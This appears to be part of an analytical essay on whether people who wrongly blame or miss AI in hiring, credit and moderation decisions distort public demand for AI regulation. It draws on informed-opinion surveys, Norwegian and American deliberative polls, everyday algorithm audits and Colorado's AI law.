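People who wrongly blame AI for a rejection may still be asking for the right thing when they want governments to regulate AI. Their demand is distorted only to the extent that it differs from the informed baseline, which is what the same people would ask for if they knew who or what had made the decision. If 70% of people want a law on AI in hiring, and 70% would still want it after learning who or what had rejected them, their mistakes have not distorted overall support for the law.

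Political scientists have often used a more ambitious standard. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's view that interests are "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". Her definition includes hindsight about how each choice would turn out, which nobody can give a survey respondent. The informed baseline changes only one of a person's beliefs, so researchers could measure it. But a demand can match the baseline and still rest on a different mistake, such as overestimating how carefully recruiters read applications.

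### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Althaus estimates informed opinion from ordinary surveys. He scores each respondent's knowledge of politics, then models how answers to a policy question vary with knowledge among people alike in income, age, party and other traits. The model predicts how each person would have answered with the top knowledge score and everything else unchanged. In American election surveys from 1988 and 1992, the real public looked more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others.

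Suppose half the public is poor and half is well off, and that 20% of the poor and 60% of the well off know a lot about AI. Among the poor, 70% of those who know little support a law on AI in hiring, as do 50% of those who know a lot. Among the well off, the figures are 60% and 55%. An ordinary poll would show 61.5% support. If everyone answered like the well-informed people in their own income group, support would be 52.5%.

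This method assumes that people who learn more will come to think like similar people who already know more. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from the Norwegian research project fAIrgov, summarises a survey of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators claimed to know the most about AI and were the keenest to use it in resettling refugees, while the citizens claimed to know the least and were the most sceptical. But administrators may like AI because it would save them work, or because it would not be judging them, so citizens might still disagree with them after learning as much.

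General knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes on foreign aid, change Americans' political judgements in ways that general knowledge scores do not capture. Similarly, a quiz about how language models work would be a poor measure of whether a job applicant knows what rejected her. Gilens also ran experiments that gave the facts to randomly chosen people, which avoids the problem with the administrators.

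### An experiment with the true source

The same approach could measure the informed baseline directly:

1. Auditors with access to internal records take a random sample of refused jobs, loans and benefits, and establish whether a learned model, a fixed rule, a human or a mixture made each decision.
2. Researchers ask the people who received these decisions what they think the source was.
3. A randomly chosen half then learn the true source. The other half read an equally long message about their case that does not mention it.
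4. Everyone says which regulations they would support. Separate questions cover learned models, fixed rules, staff workloads, reasons and appeals.

The difference in support between the two halves is the distortion caused by mistaken beliefs. If about half the public supports a proposal, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. People who had already guessed correctly are a useful check, since they learn almost nothing new from the message and their answers should barely change. If 40% had guessed wrongly and only they changed their minds, a five-point difference overall would mean a net shift of 12.5 points among them.

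Experiments that randomly assign a fictional source can show whether the source matters to people. This experiment would also take account of how often people are wrong, and in which direction. Its weakness is that participants may not believe the message, as Morris and Maes found when they labelled feedback as human, so the message should come from the auditors, not the company.

No published study seems to have done this, but some researchers have informed people about AI in other ways and then asked them again.

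### Deliberative polls on AI

A Deliberative Poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives a random sample of the public time and help to think about an issue. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the aim as "a picture of what the entire public would think under good conditions". Participants answer a survey, receive briefing materials, talk in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a control group takes both surveys without deliberating.

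Opinions can change a great deal. Colorado Politics (2026) describes a poll in which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% after participants learned, among other things, that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

The closest poll to the proposed experiment took place in Norway in June and September 2022. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people about using AI to decide where refugees should settle, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and whom to release on parole. Human staff made all three decisions at the time, according to Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*. One group of 118 people discussed these uses of AI in a five-hour online event, while a control group of 89 discussed capturing and storing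 carbon dioxide. These are the average levels of support for using AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, from the supplement to the study, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024):

| Decision | AI group, before | AI group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
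| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

After adjusting for changes in the control group, the researchers found that support had risen by 0.85 to 1.0 points, give or take about half a point. Participants also said they had learned more about how the authorities currently settle refugees and choose people for the meetings. So part of what they learned was that people, not AI, made these decisions. But they also learned about AI, heard from experts and talked to each other, and the poll cannot separate the effects of each.

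The sample was better educated than the population. The researchers drew 24,001 people from the national register and recruited 207, of whom 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. They weighted the results by age, gender and county but not by education, and the weighting made almost no difference. A person can also want the government both to use AI more and to regulate it more strictly, so these results don't show that informed Norwegians would ask for fewer rules.

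An American poll in October 2025 did ask about rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, including those on work, healthcare, housing and consumer rights. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. With samples this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine percentage points between the national groups and 18 between the Colorado groups, although comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion reduces the uncertainty. The poll covered the regulation of predictive algorithms and was not designed to find out what a tenant would ask for if she learned that a landlord had turned her down without using an algorithm.

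A cheaper method is to brief people within the survey. In two surveys, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024, 2025) described AI's benefits and the concerns about it before asking respondents about proposals. Because all respondents read the briefing, their answers can't show how much it changed their minds.

Other exercises are further from the subject. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who discussed how chatbots should behave, and a control group of 1,108. Participants thought better of AI afterwards, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford research centre CDDRL. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports what 503 people in India and the United States want from AI agents. Technology companies helped to organise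 both forums. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly to represent all of humanity, but it would consider how fast companies should develop AI.

### Four distortions

People who are mistaken about who or what made a decision may direct their demands at the wrong target, ask for the wrong remedy or the wrong amount of regulation, or ask for nothing.

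People choose the wrong target when they ask for AI regulation because of a decision made by a fixed rule. Suppose an employer's filter rejects everyone with a six-month career gap, and a rejected applicant supports a law that gives people more protection when AI makes decisions. She may have good reasons to support the law, and might still support it if she knew how the filter worked. But she is wrong to expect the law to help her. If it follows the EU's definition of AI, it won't cover the filter, and the employer can keep using it unchanged.

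People ask for the wrong remedy when they request human review of a mistake a human made, as the nurse did when a moderator removed her video about needles. A second review may use up money that could have given the first moderator more time.

People can be right about what needs regulating and still ask for too much regulation or too little. An applicant who thinks AI rejects most candidates may want a complete ban when she would otherwise accept regular testing. The Norwegian poll suggests that some people would accept more AI in public services if they knew more about it, but people who learned how the Dutch tax authority had used its risk model might well want less.

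A lack of complaints is the hardest distortion to notice. Most Americans do not think they have encountered AI in a credit decision, so they have no obvious reason to complain about credit models. Surveys may not make up for the missing complaints. In *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, Althaus found that poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do give an opinion. Small groups of well-informed people, who tend to be richer, can therefore strongly influence the results.

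Wrongly blaming AI tends to increase demand for AI laws, while failing to notice AI tends to reduce it. Let *w* be the share of people who wrongly blame AI, *m* the share who miss AI that was really used, and *g* the amount by which believing that AI decided raises support for an AI law. If *g* is the same for everyone, the net distortion is (*w* − *m*) × *g*. These numbers are invented:

| Wrongly blame AI (*w*) | Miss AI (*m*) | Total wrong | Effect of the belief (*g*) | Net distortion |
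|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | None |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 3 points too much support |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 20 points | 3 points too little support |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 0 points | None |

The public with the most mistakes has no net distortion, and two publics with the same error rate have opposite distortions. So knowing exactly how often people guess wrongly would not show whether they want too much AI regulation. A net distortion of zero can still be harmful. In the top row, 20% of people may be campaigning for a law that will not help them, while another 20% do not know that they need it.

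### Reasons and appeals for everyone

One objection is that an organisation owes people reasons, notice and an appeal however it makes its decisions. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) sets out the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people subject to power have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know which rules apply to them and how, so that they can avoid penalties and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This argument applies whether the decision is made by a model, a cut-off or a recruiter.

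The objection holds for those three demands. An applicant who says "AI rejected me, and I want to know why" deserves an answer even if a recruiter rejected her. But she may also want an audit of the model or a right to opt out of it, and those are useful only if a model was used.

### Users who find real faults

Another objection is that folk theories can help people find real faults, especially when people work together. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which ordinary users noticed and investigated harmful behaviour by software. The best known began in September 2020, when a man posted a picture of a video call on Twitter and saw that the preview showed him but cropped out a darker-skinned colleague. The preview still showed him after he flipped the picture.

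Thousands of people then joined in. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, but swapping the ties gave the same result. Twitter had tested its cropping model for bias before using it but had missed the problem. It later said that it would rely less on the model and give users more control.

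*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites behavioural studies of how users manage to find problems that experts miss. But the four cases that Shen and colleagues examined closely show that the amount of protest is a poor guide to whether a fault is real:

| What users suspected | Evidence | Attention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
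| Twitter's previews favoured white faces | Users repeated the result many times | Thousands of users and wide press coverage | Twitter promised changes |
| Twitter's previews cropped out women's heads | A few examples and little testing | Very little at first | No change that the researchers could trace to it |
| Yelp, a review site, hid good reviews of businesses that would not advertise | Nobody proved it | Almost 700 lawsuits, by the researchers' count | The lawsuits failed |
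| Booking.com would not give a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10 | Users confirmed it | Very little | Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that Yelp attracted more attention than Booking.com because business owners feared for their livelihoods and could talk to each other on Yelp's forums. Booking.com's users had no such forum and lost only some trust in hotel ratings. Booking.com's minimum score could have come from a simple formula, and users could find it without knowing whether a learned model was involved.

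The researchers started with well-known cases and searched news sites and social media for others, so their list can't show how often users are right. It includes the complaint about Apple Card, which New York's regulator did not uphold. The Twitter users could also change one detail, try again and see the result within seconds, which few people can do after a refusal. A job applicant, for example, can't keep sending an employer the same CV with one detail changed. Her best option is to compare outcomes with other applicants, but they still won't have a record of what produced those outcomes.

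### Companies that deny what they do

The evidence that people wrongly blame AI comes largely from companies that have an interest in saying so. Kelley Cotter examines this problem in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, based on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on posts, blogs and videos about the dispute over shadowbanning. She uses the term "black box gaslighting" to describe how a platform can exploit its reputation as the only real expert on its algorithms to make users doubt what they know. A user may have good evidence that something is hiding her posts, but if Instagram denies doing so, other people will tend to believe Instagram.

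A platform's denial can also be true only in a narrow sense. Inforrm (2022), a blog about media law, explains that platforms usually deny shadowbanning by using the word's 2001 meaning, although most admit to making some content less visible. They have blamed glitches, chance and dull posts for lost visibility. *Making Sense of Glitches* reports that Instagram has often blamed "technical glitches" when accounts temporarily disappeared. Yet *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) notes that YouTube and Facebook openly acknowledge reducing the reach of what they call "borderline" content.

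Cotter's argument is a good reason to be cautious about any count of people's mistakes that relies on a company's word. If Instagram would deny shadowbanning whether or not it happened, the denial is not evidence either way. The same applies to YouTube's statement about Rich White's videos. It applies less to Workday's claims, because Workday made them to a court, where the other side can challenge them.

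But users may be wrong to suspect that a platform is hiding them, even when the platform's denial is worthless. Influencers earn their living from being seen and may be quicker than most people to suspect this. Cotter warns against treating platforms as the sole source of truth, but she didn't check the users' understanding she values against Instagram's records. Her argument therefore strengthens the case for outside auditors, who could correct mistaken platforms as easily as mistaken users.

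### Objections of principle and "AI" as shorthand

Many people may object to automated decisions on principle, in which case knowing the true source of a decision would not change their view. fAIrgov describes an experiment with 4,569 people in Norway about a teacher who helps to assess students and an official who divides money between schools. Participants saw the teacher and the official as less warm and less competent if they used AI, and this made the decisions less acceptable to them. The researchers told participants when AI was involved, so misattribution can't explain the result.

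The proposed experiment would count principled objections in the informed baseline, where they belong. If people who learn that a recruiter rejected them still want to keep AI out of hiring, their demand does not come from a mistake about their own case. Some people might object to any software that judges a person, even a filter with one rule, and for them confusing a fixed rule with AI is hardly a mistake. But some objections that sound principled can change, since participants in the Norwegian poll became more willing to accept AI in parole decisions after five hours.

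"AI" can also be shorthand for an organisation that nobody can reach. White's complaint that there was "no reasoning with a calculator" was partly about the calculator and partly about having nobody to reason with. *An autoethnography of automated powerlessness* (Are, 2023) likewise combines software and helplessness in its phrase for the deletion of Instagram and TikTok accounts. If this is what people mean, many apparent misattributions are not really claims about technology, and correcting them would not address the complaint.

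This is plausible, and it would be easy to test by asking people who blame AI whether they would be satisfied if the same software stayed but they could phone someone with the power to overrule it. But the shorthand becomes a problem when a legislature takes it literally. A user who wanted somebody to answer her could end up with a law that requires companies to test their training data but doesn't give her anyone to call.

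### Rules based on AI use or on the stakes

Lawmakers can write rules that apply when an organisation uses AI, or rules that apply when a decision matters enough to the person. Colorado's original law took the first approach. Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, gives the example of an automated recruiting tool at Amazon. If the tool significantly influenced hiring, Amazon would have had to tell candidates it was using AI. Rejected candidates could have learned what data the tool had used, corrected errors, contested the decision and asked for human review. The law would not have given these rights to a candidate rejected by a biased manager.

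Companies and schools warned that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The group's proposed law therefore offered human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Government Technology notes that this does not seem to guarantee a review to everyone who asks. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the proposal became the basis for Colorado's 2026 law. It adds that Utah and Texas have also cut back their AI laws, while California adopted detailed rules on automated decisions in 2025.

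Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. A fixed filter rejects 300, a learned model 200 and recruiters 500. If 5% of the people with a right to human review use it, and each review takes half an hour, the two kinds of law compare as follows:

| Rule applies when | Applicants with the right | Reviews | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer uses a learned model | 200 | 10 | 5 hours |
| The decision is about a job | 1,000 | 50 | 25 hours |

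A law that applies only when AI is used is cheaper for the employer, but 800 applicants have no right to a review, and some of the other 200 may not know to ask for one. The employer also has a reason to argue that its software is not AI, or to replace a well-tested model with a crude filter.

A law based on the stakes gives all 1,000 the same right, so nobody loses it by guessing wrongly. But reasons and appeals won't reveal that a model gives slightly lower scores to older applicants, because the pattern shows up only across thousands of cases. Finding it takes systematic testing, which is easier to require for a model that an employer can rerun on old applications than for a recruiter who has forgotten them. If the law covered only high-stakes decisions, it would also leave out small ones that software makes in huge numbers, such as hiding posts. A shopkeeper who hires one assistant a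 year may also find it hard to give written reasons to 60 people.

The two kinds of legal rules can work together. Requirements to give reasons and allow appeals suit all high-stakes decisions, because people need them whether a person or a machine decided. Requirements to test for bias and check training data suit decisions that use AI, because they address faults particular to learned models, and regulators can enforce them even if nobody has noticed that a model is in use. Fixed rules such as the six-month filter would still go without systematic testing unless the law also required employers to check how many people each rule rejects and whether those people could have done the job.
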